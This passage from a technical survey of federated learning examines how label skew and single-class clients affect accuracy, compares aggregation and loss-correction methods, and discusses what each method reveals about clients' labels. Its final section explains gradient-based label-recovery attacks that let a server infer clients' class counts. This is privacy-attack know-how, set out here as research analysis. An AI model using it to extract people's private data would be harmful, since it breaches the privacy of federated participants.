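In NIID-Bench's single-class split, FedAvg scored 10.0% on CIFAR-10, the same as a model that puts every image in one class. SCAFFOLD and FedNova did not improve over the rounds, and the curves of FedAvg and FedProx were very unstable. Li and colleagues found that FedProx can do significantly better than the other three in this split. Results on MNIST varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points for FedNova over three trials, so a single run of a single-class experiment is weak evidence.

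Later algorithms have not solved the problem by themselves. Ye and colleagues compared fifteen existing methods with one CIFAR-10 class per client. Nine share model weights, like FedAvg, and six share predictions on a common set of unlabelled images. None exceeded 12.7% accuracy. Their own method, which also lets clients mark unfamiliar images as "unknown", reached 67.3%, close to its 68.2% for two classes per client.

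This result relied on every participant having access to the same unlabelled public images, which the usual FedAvg setup doesn't require. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself and made up 10% of the training set. At test time the method also combines the predictions of all ten clients' models, while FedAvg uses one averaged model. A group of hospitals would have to find suitable public scans before it could expect a similar gain.

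Long local training also contributes to the baselines' near-random accuracy. Ye and colleagues used 15 rounds with 20 local passes each, or about 1,400 steps per round for a client with 4,500 images. As shown earlier, FedAvg with all clients present and one full-batch step per round is ordinary gradient descent, even if each client has a single class. The collapse therefore comes from combining single-class clients with many local steps, and avoiding it by taking fewer local steps requires far more communication.

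Li and colleagues give speaker recognition as a real example of single-class clients, since each phone holds only its owner's voice. The label is the person, so every new client adds a class. A ten-class image dataset divided among ten clients does not reproduce this growth in classes.

### Why the same Dirichlet parameter gives different losses

Papers often describe label skew with one number, such as α = 0.1. That number can mean different things in the two versions of the Dirichlet method, as explained earlier. Even when the definition is the same, the loss in accuracy depends on the rest of the experiment.

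**The dataset and the number of clients.** *Federated Dataset Simulation* trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 100 rounds with one local pass per round. It used Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and Food101 (101 dishes). The table shows accuracy on shuffled data and the points lost under label skew.

| Dataset | Clients | Shuffled data | Lost at α = 1 | Lost at α = 0.1 |
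|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 74.5% | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 74.6% | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 74.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Food101 | 5 | 77.2% | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Food101 | 10 | 74.4% | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Food101 | 20 | 70.4% | 1.6 | 6.2 |

The same parameter lowered accuracy about twice as much or more on Food101 as on Tiny ImageNet. Even without skew, accuracy on Food101 fell by almost seven points when the number of clients rose from 5 to 20. With one local pass, a client with a quarter of the data takes a quarter of the steps, so the model trains less in the same number of rounds. NIID-Bench also found lower accuracy with more clients after 50 rounds, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on small local datasets. Accuracy losses from different papers are comparable only if each paper measures them against an equal or shuffled split with the same number of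 clients.

**Local training and client sampling.** Li and colleagues tried 10, 20, 40 and 80 local passes for FedAvg on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was highest with 20 passes when each client had two classes, but with 10 when each had three classes or the split used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. With two classes per client, 80 passes clearly reduced the accuracy of every algorithm. Fixing the number of passes in advance therefore favours some splits over others. Sampling only some clients per round made training in NIID-Bench unstable, so the reported accuracy also depended on the round in which training stopped.

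Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training these values come from the current batch, and the layer stores running averages for later use. In FedAvg, the server averages the stored values too. Suppose a feature has a mean of +3 at one single-class client and −3 at another, with a variance of 1 at each. The averaged mean is 0, which is correct for the pooled data. But the averaged variance is 1, while the pooled variance is 10 because it includes the difference between the clients' means. The layer then divides by 1 instead of 3.2, so its outputs are about three times too large.

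Li and colleagues name batch normalisation as a source of unstable training on skewed data. They suggest averaging the learned parameters but not each client's stored statistics. That suits clients that keep their own version of the model, but the server still needs statistics for the shared model. ResNets normally contain batch normalisation layers and the small network in NIID-Bench's main experiments does not, which is another reason the same split can affect the two differently.

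**A pretrained start.** Many experiments start from random parameters, but a developer can start from a network already trained on a large public dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis cite earlier studies in which a pretrained start reduced the harm from differences between clients and closed much of the gap to pooled training. *Federated Dataset Simulation* reports a second set of experiments on Tiny ImageNet, with ten clients and α = 0.1, in which FedAvg reached 33.0% accuracy from a random start and 54.7% from a pretrained one. The pretrained FedAvg model in the table above reached 71.6% with the same dataset, number of clients, α and type of network, so the 17-point difference came from the other training settings.

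Pretraining helped less in the 2025 assessment. Jimenez and colleagues compared their plain network on CIFAR-10 with two pretrained ones, EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV2. The pretrained networks were less accurate than the plain one at the most extreme skew. The researchers attribute this to clients updating only the last layers, which are the most exposed to each client's labels.

Perifanis and Pavlidis also trained only the output layer, on ten skewed clients for 50 rounds, and accuracy barely changed, from 97.66% to 97.64%. Their model had already learned the same ten classes of sketches on pooled data before the federated stage, so it made few errors and the updates were small. About 80% of the images in their test set had been used in that earlier training. The experiment shows that skewed clients need not ruin a good model, but not that a pretrained network can learn new classes from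 such clients.

### Splitting by features instead of labels

Experiments with other kinds of skew suggested that label skew matters most. In NIID-Bench, added image noise and unequal client sizes had little effect on FedAvg's accuracy in most cases. Jimenez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 by the average values of each image's features and found 66.3% accuracy at a feature distance of 0.9, compared with 66.4% at zero. Combining skews can lower accuracy further. Li and colleagues measured 70.4% with equal clients, 68.9% with noise, 68.2% with label skew and 66.1% with both.

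But differences in noise and average values have little effect on an image network. In November 2026, *Federated Dataset Simulation* tested differences that matter more to the task. It passed every image through a network pretrained without labels, then used the resulting features to group the images into one cluster per client. Each client therefore specialised in a kind of content, such as certain objects or scenes. With ten clients, this feature split lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 9.8 points on Tiny ImageNet and 11.3 on Food101, compared with 3.1 and 8.0 for the label split at α = 0.1. With 20 clients on Food101, however, the label split lowered accuracy more, by 6.2 points compared with 4.1 for the feature split.

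The type of split also changed which aggregation method looked best. The next table gives the accuracy of seven methods on Tiny ImageNet with ten clients, averaged over three runs, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Method | Label split, random start | Feature split, random start | Label split, pretrained | Feature split, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 33.0 (3) | 24.9 (4) | 54.7 (3) | 42.1 (4) |
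| FedProx | 33.1 (2) | 24.9 (3) | 54.2 (5) | 43.0 (2) |
| SCAFFOLD | 33.2 (1) | 24.5 (6) | 55.6 (1) | 40.9 (5) |
| FedNova | 32.9 (4) | 20.0 (7) | 54.2 (4) | 26.3 (7) |
| FedDyn | 30.9 (6) | 25.1 (2) | 53.1 (7) | 36.4 (6) |
| FedLC | 32.3 (5) | 24.8 (5) | 53.4 (6) | 42.4 (3) |
| FedSAM | 30.2 (7) | 26.0 (1) | 55.5 (2) | 45.7 (1) |

SCAFFOLD came first on the label split from both starting points. FedSAM, which steers local training towards parameters around which the loss changes little, came first on the feature split. From a random start, it had come last on the label split.

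Some of this reshuffling is noise. FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD are within 0.2 points of each other on the label split from a random start, so their order means little. The rank correlation between the label split and the feature split was −0.57 from a random start and 0.18 from a pretrained one. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a magnitude of about 0.79 with only seven methods. The pretrained results are firmer evidence. The seven methods span 2.6 points on the label split and 19.3 points on the feature split. FedSAM leads the second-best method on the feature split by 2.7 points, with a standard deviation below 0.1 for both.

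The comparison also does not isolate features from labels. Clusters of similar images tend to contain few classes, and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between clients' label mixes was 0.66 for the feature split and 0.57 for the label split. The distance between clients' features was almost 18 times larger for the feature split. Clients in the feature split therefore differed both in which classes they held and in how their images looked. A label split leaves out the second difference because it hands out the images of each class at random.

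A ranking of methods from label splits alone is valid for clients that differ in little besides their labels. It can support the claim that a method copes with missing classes, but it is weak evidence for choosing that method for hospitals with different scanners and patients, especially when the method wins by a fraction of a percentage point.

*Federated Dataset Simulation* also measured three datasets that come with natural clients: skin photographs from six sources, handwriting from 3,550 writers and office objects from four image collections. The label divergence between their clients was 0.12, 0.13 and 0.01, compared with 0.57 for the label split on Tiny ImageNet. Their clients' features differed more than under that split, but less than under a feature split of the same datasets. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, and three examples cannot represent all federations.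 For these three, a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 would exaggerate the differences in labels and understate those in features.

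## Training methods for absent classes and single-class clients

Some methods for handling label skew limit how far a client's model moves during local training or change the loss it minimises. Others have clients share, for example, predictions or image generators instead of a trained classifier. The methods also differ in how much they reveal about a client's labels.

### Limiting how far clients drift

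FedProx, which *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced, adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the global model $\theta_t$ it received:

$$F_k(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2$$

The penalty's gradient, $\mu(\theta-\theta_t)$, is zero at the start of a round, so the first local step is the same as in FedAvg. It grows as the client's parameters move away from $\theta_t$. An absent class's bias stops falling when the size of the penalty's gradient for that bias equals the average probability that the model still gives to the class.

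For example, take the earlier client that holds only class A of four, with a model that has only biases and starts at 25% for each class. If the client trains until its model stops changing, it ends up here:

| Penalty $\mu$ | Probability of A | Probability of each absent class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | approaches 100% | approaches 0% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 6% |
| 1 | 42% | 19% |

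A FedProx penalty strong enough to protect the absent classes also stops the client from learning its own class, because it restricts every parameter equally. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) found that FedProx has the same convergence rate as FedAvg even with the best penalty.

FedProx's measured gains over FedAvg are small. *MAP* (Li and colleagues) gave each of 100 clients a random number of classes, from two to all of them. Averaged over eight combinations of dataset and network, FedProx reached 65.3% accuracy and FedAvg 64.0%. With one CIFAR-10 class per client, *FederatedFactory* (Moleri, Internò and colleagues, 2026) measured 18.1% for FedProx and 11.4% for FedAvg. FedProx does not require clients to send anything extra.

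SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step instead. As Karimireddy and colleagues describe it, each client keeps a control variate $c_k$, which estimates its own gradient, and the server keeps an overall variate $c$. A local step is then

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(g_k(\theta)-c_k+c\big)$$

where $g_k$ is the client's gradient on the current batch. Subtracting $c_k$ removes the client's own pull, and adding $c$ puts the group's pull in its place. After $m$ local steps, the client can update its variate to the average of the gradients it has just computed:

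$$c_k^{\text{new}}=c_k-c+\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t+1}^k}{m\eta}$$

In *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, the ideal correction cancels the client's gradient at the shared optimum. In the bias-only model, an up-to-date variate does this exactly. The client with only class A starts with the gradient (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Its variate has the same values, so with $c=0$ the model doesn't move.

The correction fails when the variate is out of date. Suppose the client last took part when the model was untrained, and the model now gives A a probability of 90% on the client's data. The gradient for A's bias is −0.10, but the client still subtracts −0.75, so the corrected gradient is +0.65 and the client lowers the score of the only class it holds. The variate also stays fixed during a round, while hundreds of local steps change the gradient it is meant to cancel. Because the variate contains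 no samples of an absent class, the client still can't learn what distinguishes that class from its own.

In the *MAP* experiments, SCAFFOLD averaged 66.6% accuracy, 2.6 points above FedAvg, but it was 3.5 points below FedAvg on CIFAR-100 with one of the two networks. Moleri and colleagues measured 13.0% accuracy for SCAFFOLD when each client held one CIFAR-10 class. On a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.1, SCAFFOLD reached 79.3% and FedAvg 89.8%.

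SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic, since clients and server exchange variates as well as models. With the update rule above, the server can calculate the variate from the returned model, so sending it gives the server no new information. In another version, the client makes an extra pass over its data and sends the gradient at the global model. The bias entries of that gradient reflect the client's class shares without the distortion from many local steps.

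### Changing the local loss

A more targeted repair changes how the loss treats each class's score. FedRS uses a restricted softmax, which multiplies the scores of absent classes by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 during local training:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{\alpha_j q_j}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha_i q_i}},\qquad \alpha_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the client holds class } j\\ \alpha & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

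The gradient on an absent class's weight row is then $\alpha p_j$ times the sample's features, instead of $p_j$ times them. At $\alpha=0$ the row does not change, apart from any weight decay. The formula reduces to the ordinary softmax at $\alpha=1$.

Logit calibration instead weights each class by its share $s_j$ of the client's data:

$$p_j=\frac{s_j\,e^{q_j}}{\sum_i s_i\,e^{q_i}}$$

This lowers the scores of scarce classes inside the loss, so the model has to raise them further. An absent class has a share of zero and disappears from the formula.

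The missing-class client from the earlier example has half its data in class A, a quarter each in B and C, and none in D. Suppose the model gives one of the client's A samples scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 for classes A, B, C and D.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | Push on D's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 46% | 17% | 10% | 28% | 0.28 |
| FedRS, $\alpha=0.9$ | 47% | 17% | 11% | 25% | 0.22 |
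| FedRS, $\alpha=0.5$ | 53% | 20% | 12% | 15% | 0.08 |
| Calibrated softmax | 77% | 14% | 9% | 0% | 0 |

Li and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in *MAP* and preferred 0.9, which removes only a fifth of the push in this example. Stopping the push completely has a drawback, because the earlier layers keep changing while the absent class's row stays where it was. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) calls such rows stale and gives each absent class a small artificial share instead of zero. FedRS averaged 66.6% in the *MAP* comparison, the same as SCAFFOLD, and adding the restricted softmax to SCAFFOLD did not improve it (66.4%).

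FedLC, the best-known calibration method, comes from *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022). It subtracts an amount that depends on $n_j$, the client's number of samples in class $j$, and leaves the correct class $y$ out of the denominator:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\,q_y-\tau n_y^{-1/4}}}{\sum_{i\neq y}e^{\,q_i-\tau n_i^{-1/4}}}$$

With $\tau=1$, this method subtracts 0.16 from the score of a class with 1,600 samples and 0.5 from the score of a class with 16. The subtraction grows without bound as $n_j$ approaches zero, so this method also excludes absent classes.

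In that paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 with two shards per client, FedLC reached 61.9%, FedRS 55.9% and FedAvg 52.2%. FedLC's gain over FedAvg was 17 points on a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.05 and almost 9 points on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that researchers usually divide by writer. But the gain shrank with longer local training. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, it fell from 16 points with one local pass per round to 1.4 points with 20.

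Guo and colleagues later reran these methods alongside their own, FedVLS. All ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds, with ten local passes per round. The table shows the global model's best CIFAR-10 accuracy at any point in training.

| Method | Dirichlet 0.5 | Dirichlet 0.1 | Dirichlet 0.05 | Two shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.5% | 82.0% | 62.9% | 44.6% |
| FedProx | 92.2% | 82.7% | 63.1% | 48.7% |
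| FedRS | 92.6% | 84.0% | 63.2% | 42.2% |
| FedLC | 92.0% | 82.2% | 57.3% | 55.1% |
| FedVLS | 92.7% | 84.4% | 75.7% | 68.0% |

Guo and colleagues found that FedLC was 5.6 points worse than FedAvg at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, where FedLC's own paper had reported a 17-point gain. They attribute this to the many classes that each client lacks at this skew. The calibrated loss stays the same whatever score the model gives an absent class, so it does nothing to preserve what the global model had learned about that class. The two studies used different networks and numbers of clients, so neither result shows how much FedLC helps in general.

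FedVLS adds two terms to the calibrated loss. The first is distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs. The client compares its scores for its absent classes, the set $O$, with those of the global model it received:

$$L_{\text{dis}}=\sum_{o\in O}q^{g}_o\ln\frac{q^{g}_o}{q_o},\qquad q_o=\frac{e^{f_o}}{\sum_{c\in O}e^{f_c}}$$

Here $f_o$ is the client model's score for class $o$, and $q^g_o$ is the same softmax computed with the global model's scores. The client can compute this on its own samples, without data from the absent classes. The second term penalises high scores for the client's common classes on samples from other classes.

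The distillation term is always 0 for a client that lacks exactly one class. The set $O$ then contains only D, so $q_D$ is 1 in both models and the logarithm is 0. The term preserves the differences between the absent classes' scores, but not their level relative to the classes that the client holds. Only the second term therefore affects this client, and it gives D no weight but helps it indirectly by holding down the scores of A, B and C.

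The gains in the table come from clients that lack several classes. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, adding distillation to the calibrated loss raised accuracy from 57.3% to 71.5%, adding the penalty alone raised it to 70.3%, and using both gave 75.7%. Two other distillation methods, FedNTD (not-true distillation) and FedLMD, did about as well on two shards, reaching 67.4% and 68.5%.

FedRS, FedLC and FedVLS use the client's class counts on its own device, so the client sends only its model. These methods can still make it easier to infer from the model which classes the client lacks. If a loss leaves out absent classes, the gradient doesn't change their biases or weights. The server gets these back unchanged, or shrunk by a predictable factor if the client uses weight decay, so it can identify the absent classes.

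Some methods require clients' label counts. *FedSLD* (2021), designed for medical images, assumes that the federation may know how many samples of each class every client has, and uses these counts to estimate the overall class shares. Sharing the counts reveals the information that a label distribution inference attack tries to obtain.

### Learning from one class at a time

Single-class clients are harder to train if they are not allowed to see the other classes' rows of the output layer. In speaker or face recognition, for example, a person's weight row is sensitive. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studies clients that receive the shared layers and only their own class's row.

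Their models treat an input's features $g(x)$ and a class's row $w_c$ as points in the same space, and choose the class whose row is nearest. With access to all classes, a suitable loss is

$$d\big(g(x),w_y\big)^2+\sum_{c\neq y}\max\big(0,\;\nu-d(g(x),w_c)\big)^2$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\nu$ is the margin that should separate an input from the wrong classes. The first term pulls an input towards its own class, and the sum pushes it away from the others. A client with a single row can compute only the pull.

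If single-class clients train only by pulling each input towards its class's row, a useless solution minimizes the loss. The shared layers can send every input to one point $u$, and every client can move its row to $u$. Every distance and every client's loss is then zero, but all classes are equally near to every input, so the model can only guess. A softmax over only the client's own class doesn't help, because the probability is always 1, so the loss is always 0 and the client learns nothing.

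Yu and colleagues prove a bound that shows what is missing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between an input and its own class's row, and $\rho$ the smallest distance between any two rows. Then

$$P(\text{misclassification})\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho}$$

Clients can reduce $\varepsilon$ by themselves, but only the server sees all the rows and can keep $\rho$ large. Their method, FedAwS, therefore adds a step at the server. In each round the clients train with the pull, and the server averages the shared layers but keeps each client's row as it is. It then takes a gradient step on

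$$\sum_{c}\sum_{c'\neq c}\max\big(0,\;\nu-d(w_c,w_{c'})\big)^2$$

which moves apart any two rows closer than $\nu$. With many classes, the server pushes each row away only from its nearest neighbours.

The next table gives the share of test inputs for which the model's top answer was correct. The last column shows results for ordinary training with all classes available. The three largest datasets contain products or Wikipedia articles.

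| Dataset | Classes | Pull only | Pull, fixed random rows | FedAwS | All classes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-8) | 10 | 10.7% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-32) | 100 | 1.0% | 65.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |
| AmazonCat | 13,330 | 3.4% | 64.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| WikiLSHTC | 325,056 | 7.6% | 7.9% | 37.2% | 54.1% |
| Amazon670K | 670,091 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 35.2% |

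On CIFAR-10, keeping the rows at their random starting positions recovers most of the accuracy. Yu and colleagues explain that ten random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, and that the ten classes are unrelated. With hundreds of thousands of classes, fixed random rows fail and the server's step accounts for most of the gain.

The 10.7% is for pull-only training, not ordinary FedAvg, in which clients receive every row. The basic algorithm also takes one gradient step per round, though it allows more steps, and a single step avoids most client drift. When Li and colleagues tested FedAwS for *MAP* on clients with two or more classes and 5 to 40 local passes, it averaged 65.0%, one point above FedAvg.

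FedAwS hides each class's row from the other clients but not from the server, which must identify the class a client holds to send the right row. The method has no formal privacy guarantee, though clients could add noise to their updates.

### Sharing something other than an averaged classifier

FedConcat, introduced in *Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation*, joins feature extractors side by side instead of averaging them. The server groups clients by their label mixes, each group trains its own model, and the clients then train a final layer on the combined features. This keeps the features one group learned even if another group never needed them. Guo and colleagues report that FedConcat scored 62.0% on CIFAR-10 with two shards per client, 17 points above FedAvg, but beat it by only 1.4 points at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05. The combined model grows with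 the number of groups, and the server needs the clients' label mixes, or estimates of them, to form the groups.

FedCC, the method by Ye and colleagues that reached 67.3% with one CIFAR-10 class per client, shares predictions instead of parameters. It adds an "unknown" class to every client's model, and each round works as follows:

1. Each client trains on its own labelled data, then applies its model to a set of unlabelled public images.
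2. It labels every public image with a mixture of the class its model predicts and "unknown". The share of the predicted class is larger if the model is confident about the image, and smaller if the client lacks many classes.
3. It trains again on its own data and these labels together, then sends the server its predictions for the public images.
4. The server averages the predictions, giving more weight to clients that assign a low probability to "unknown". It then removes the "unknown" entry, rescales the rest to add up to 1 and returns the result for clients to copy in the next round.

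The formula for the mixture explains why this works for single-class clients. The share of the predicted class is

$$\frac{w_l-w_x}{w_l+w_u}$$

where $w_l$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for a blank image, $w_u$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of classes that are scarce or absent, and $w_x$ is the entropy of the prediction for the image itself, up to a maximum of $w_l$. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a client with one class of ten always predicts that class, $w_l$ is about 0.009 after the method's smoothing and $w_u$ is 2.3, so the predicted class gets at most 0.4% of the label. The client in effect learns to separate its own images from the public ones. These supply the negative examples that single-class clients otherwise lack, although about a tenth of them belong to the client's own class.

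Suppose ten such clients classify a photograph of a cat. The cat client assigns 70% to "cat" and 30% to "unknown", and each of the others assigns 5% to its own class and 95% to "unknown". After weighting and rescaling, "cat" gets 96%. If the clients had no "unknown" option and each assigned 100% to its own class, a plain average would give each class 10%.

FedCC loses this advantage when each client holds most classes. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, it scored 74.7%, and several existing methods scored higher, up to 76.6%.

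Ye and colleagues calculate the mixture from entropies because using class probabilities would risk leaking private information. But each client still sends the server its predictions for the public images and, at the end of training, its whole model. If a client's predictions mark everything except cats as unknown, they reveal which class it holds.

In FederatedFactory, by Moleri and colleagues, each client trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on each class it holds and sends these generators to the server once. The server generates the same number of artificial images for every class and trains an ordinary classifier on them. In a version without a server, each client receives all the other clients' generators, adds artificial images of its missing classes to its own real data and trains a classifier. The clients then multiply their classifiers' probabilities to make a joint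 prediction.

They tested this with one class per client on five datasets:

| Dataset | FedAvg | Server version | Serverless version | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.4% | 84.3% | 90.6% | 94.7% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 21.9% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 18.1% | 67.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% |
| RetinaMNIST (eye scans) | 43.5% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 48.2% | 62.1% | 69.9% | 70.4% |

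Generators close most of the gap to training on pooled data on four of the datasets, but PathMNIST remains about 17 points behind. The FedAvg scores on RetinaMNIST and ISIC2019 are misleadingly high because the classes have unequal sizes and the failed model gives every image the same common label. Moleri and colleagues tested the generators only on single-class clients. On the Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.1, they ran only the existing methods.

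On CIFAR-10, the server version transferred 1.9 gigabytes in total, compared with 359 gigabytes for FedAvg. But training the generators raised the computation to about 40 times that of FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and about 800 times on ISIC2019, which has larger images.

FederatedFactory also reveals the most about clients' data. The recipients learn which classes each client holds and, if clients hold several classes, how many samples of each. They can generate as many images resembling the client's as they want. Moleri and colleagues prove that the classifier's extra loss shrinks as each generator gets closer to the client's true data distribution, so generators that make the classifier more accurate also reveal more about the client's data. Generators can also memorise training images. The paper's comparison of real and artificial images in a feature space found no exact overlaps, but Moleri and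 colleagues acknowledge that this is no formal guarantee and that attackers might extract training data.

### Clients that know or label only some classes

All the methods above except FedAwS assume that every client knows the full list of classes. Clients may want to keep even that list private. *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets* (Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson, 2025) gives the example of competing drug companies that train a shared model of adverse reactions. A list of the compounds a company classifies would reveal its research plans to its rivals.

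In one version of FedAvg, the server sends each client the shared layers and only the output rows for the client's own classes. The client trains with a softmax over those classes, and the server then averages each row over the clients that hold the class, weighted by sample count. Clients don't train the model to give lower scores to classes they lack, because they never receive those rows.

Averaging rows from different softmaxes can work because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. If the full model gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, a client with only the first two classes should give them 67% and 33%. The first is still twice as likely as the second, so the same two rows work for both models. This reasoning holds only if the shared features are right for every client and the clients' labels agree on how likely one class is relative to another.

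If the features do not suit every client, Breitholtz and colleagues add a tuning step in which the server adjusts the global model on unlabelled images until its class ratios match those of the clients' models. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with 2 to 10 classes per client. Every method lost substantial accuracy as clients held fewer classes. The adapted methods did about as well with private label lists as the standard ones did with public lists. Tuning often helped but made results more variable. FedRS could not be used with private lists, because a client needs the full list to scale down its absent classes.

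This approach can't train single-class clients, because their softmax would have only one entry, so the tests started at two classes per client. The label lists are also private only from other clients, since the server needs every client's list to decide which rows to send.

One medical scan can show several conditions, so the model often gives each condition its own yes-or-no probability instead of using a softmax. A hospital may have checked its scans for only some of these conditions. In an ordinary dataset, a photo labeled "cat" is a negative example for "dog", but a scan that nobody checked for fluid around the lungs may still show fluid, so it can't be treated as a negative example.

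Suppose two hospitals each have the same number of scans with a certain shadow, and 80% of those patients have fluid around the lungs. Hospital A labels the fluid, but hospital B labels only pneumonia and has a zero for fluid on every scan. A single model that fits both hospitals' labels equally well gives a scan with the shadow a 40% chance of fluid. At a 50% threshold, the model would miss every case it should have found from the shadow. FedProx and SCAFFOLD cannot fix this, because they help clients agree on a model that fits all the labels, including the false ones.

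Hospital B, which does not record fluid, should leave it out of its loss so that its scans neither raise nor lower the fluid score. The server should then average the output row for fluid only over hospitals that record it. If B's unchanged row is included, the averaged row moves only half as far in each round. The server therefore needs a list of the conditions each hospital records, but not the number of patients with each condition.

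## Reading label shares from a client's update

A server can run the output-layer formulas backwards. After one plain gradient step, the bias gradient of class $j$ is $\bar p_j - s_j$, so the class's share of the client's data is

$$s_j=\bar p_j-g_{b_j}$$

The server can read $g_{b_j}$ from the update, but not $\bar p_j$, the average probability the model assigns to class $j$ on the client's samples. Label recovery attacks differ mainly in how they estimate $\bar p_j$ and how they handle clients that take many local steps.

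### One sample, then a batch

The one-sample sign rule, known as iDLG, was developed to help reconstruct images. An earlier attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), searched for an image and a label that together would produce the client's gradient, but it often found the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues found that DLG identified the correct label 89.9% of the time on MNIST, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on face photographs of 5,749 people. The sign rule identified the label correctly every time, so the attack only had to search for the image.

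The rule also works on the weights alone. For one sample, each weight row's gradient is the same list of features multiplied by a number specific to that row's class, which is negative only for the correct class. The correct class's gradient therefore points in the opposite direction to all the others, whatever the activation function.

Zhao and colleagues state that their rule, iDLG, needs each sample's gradient separately, which a FedAvg client never sends. In *AFGI* (2024), iDLG trailed a method built for batches by more than 20%, even with two images per batch. The batch method recovered 98.9% of the labels in batches of two and 79% in batches of 64.

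GradInversion, a 2021 attack, could recover the labels of a whole batch, but *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that it requires every image in the batch to have a different label. Labels always repeat when a single-class client uses batches of two or more, or when a client trains on ten classes in batches of 32.

### Counting repeated labels

Multiplying the formula for $s_j$ by the batch size $B$ gives the number of samples of class $j$ in the batch:

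$$n_j=\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_{ij}-B\,g_{b_j}$$

*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes how later attacks estimate this count. LLG, from 2021, uses the size of the gradients as well as their direction. The method from *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, which later papers call ZLG, feeds dummy inputs to the model and uses the resulting probabilities in place of the unknown sum. It uses the gradient of the weight rows, so it must also estimate the size of the features.

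iLRG, from 2023, estimates a separate set of probabilities for each class. It divides the gradient of a class's weight row by the gradient of its bias, which gives roughly the average features of that class's samples. In the chest scan example, dividing the tumour row's gradient (−0.910, −1.820) by −0.910 gives (1, 2), exactly the features of the scan. In a mixed batch the result is only approximate, because samples of other classes also contribute to the row. The server then runs these features through the output layer to get the probabilities and works out the counts from them.

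All these formulas describe a single step. One extension to FedAvg estimates the probabilities at the global model and at the client's returned model and assumes that they changed linearly between the two. For the earlier client with only class A, treating its four steps as four copies of the first gave A a share of 72%. Assuming linear change gives 93% for A and 2% for each of the other classes. The estimate for A is still below the true 100% because the probability of A rises fastest in the early steps.

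### Solving for the shares with the model's own errors

*Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* introduced RLU, which replaces the unknown probabilities with the model's typical errors. Let $S_{n,j}$ be the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ on samples of class $n$. After one step, the expected change in the bias of class $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{\Delta b_j}{\eta}=s_j\sum_{n\ne j}S_{j,n}-\sum_{n\ne j}s_n\,S_{n,j}$$

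The first term is the pull from the client's samples of class $j$, and the second is the push from all its other samples. Each class has one such equation. RLU looks for the shares that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two sides of these equations, with every share between 0 and 1 and all shares adding up to 1.

Take the earlier model that often mistakes other classes for B. A client with equal shares of four classes changed its biases by η(0.01, −0.03, 0.01, 0.01). A server that assumed an error of 0.02 for every class would conclude that the client has no B samples and a third of its data in each of the other classes. With the correct errors, 0.05 towards B and 0.01 towards each other class, the equations for A and B become

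$$0.08\,s_A-0.01=0.01,\qquad 0.08\,s_B-0.05=-0.03$$

and both shares come out at 25%.

To estimate the errors, the server runs the global model on auxiliary data, with 100 samples per class in most experiments. It fits a normal distribution to the logits of each class, draws random logits from that distribution and averages their softmax probabilities. With five samples per class, accuracy fell by at most about three points.

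For several local steps, the server also measures the errors of the returned model, so it knows them at the start and the end of local training. It fills in the steps between by simulation:

1. It solves the equations with the average of the starting and final errors, which gives a first guess of the label counts.
2. From that guess it computes how the biases should change in each step, how the logits should follow, and what the errors should then be.
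3. It compares the simulated final errors with those of the returned model. If the simulated model predicts a class too rarely, the guess for that class was too low.
4. It adjusts the guess and repeats, five or ten times in the experiments.

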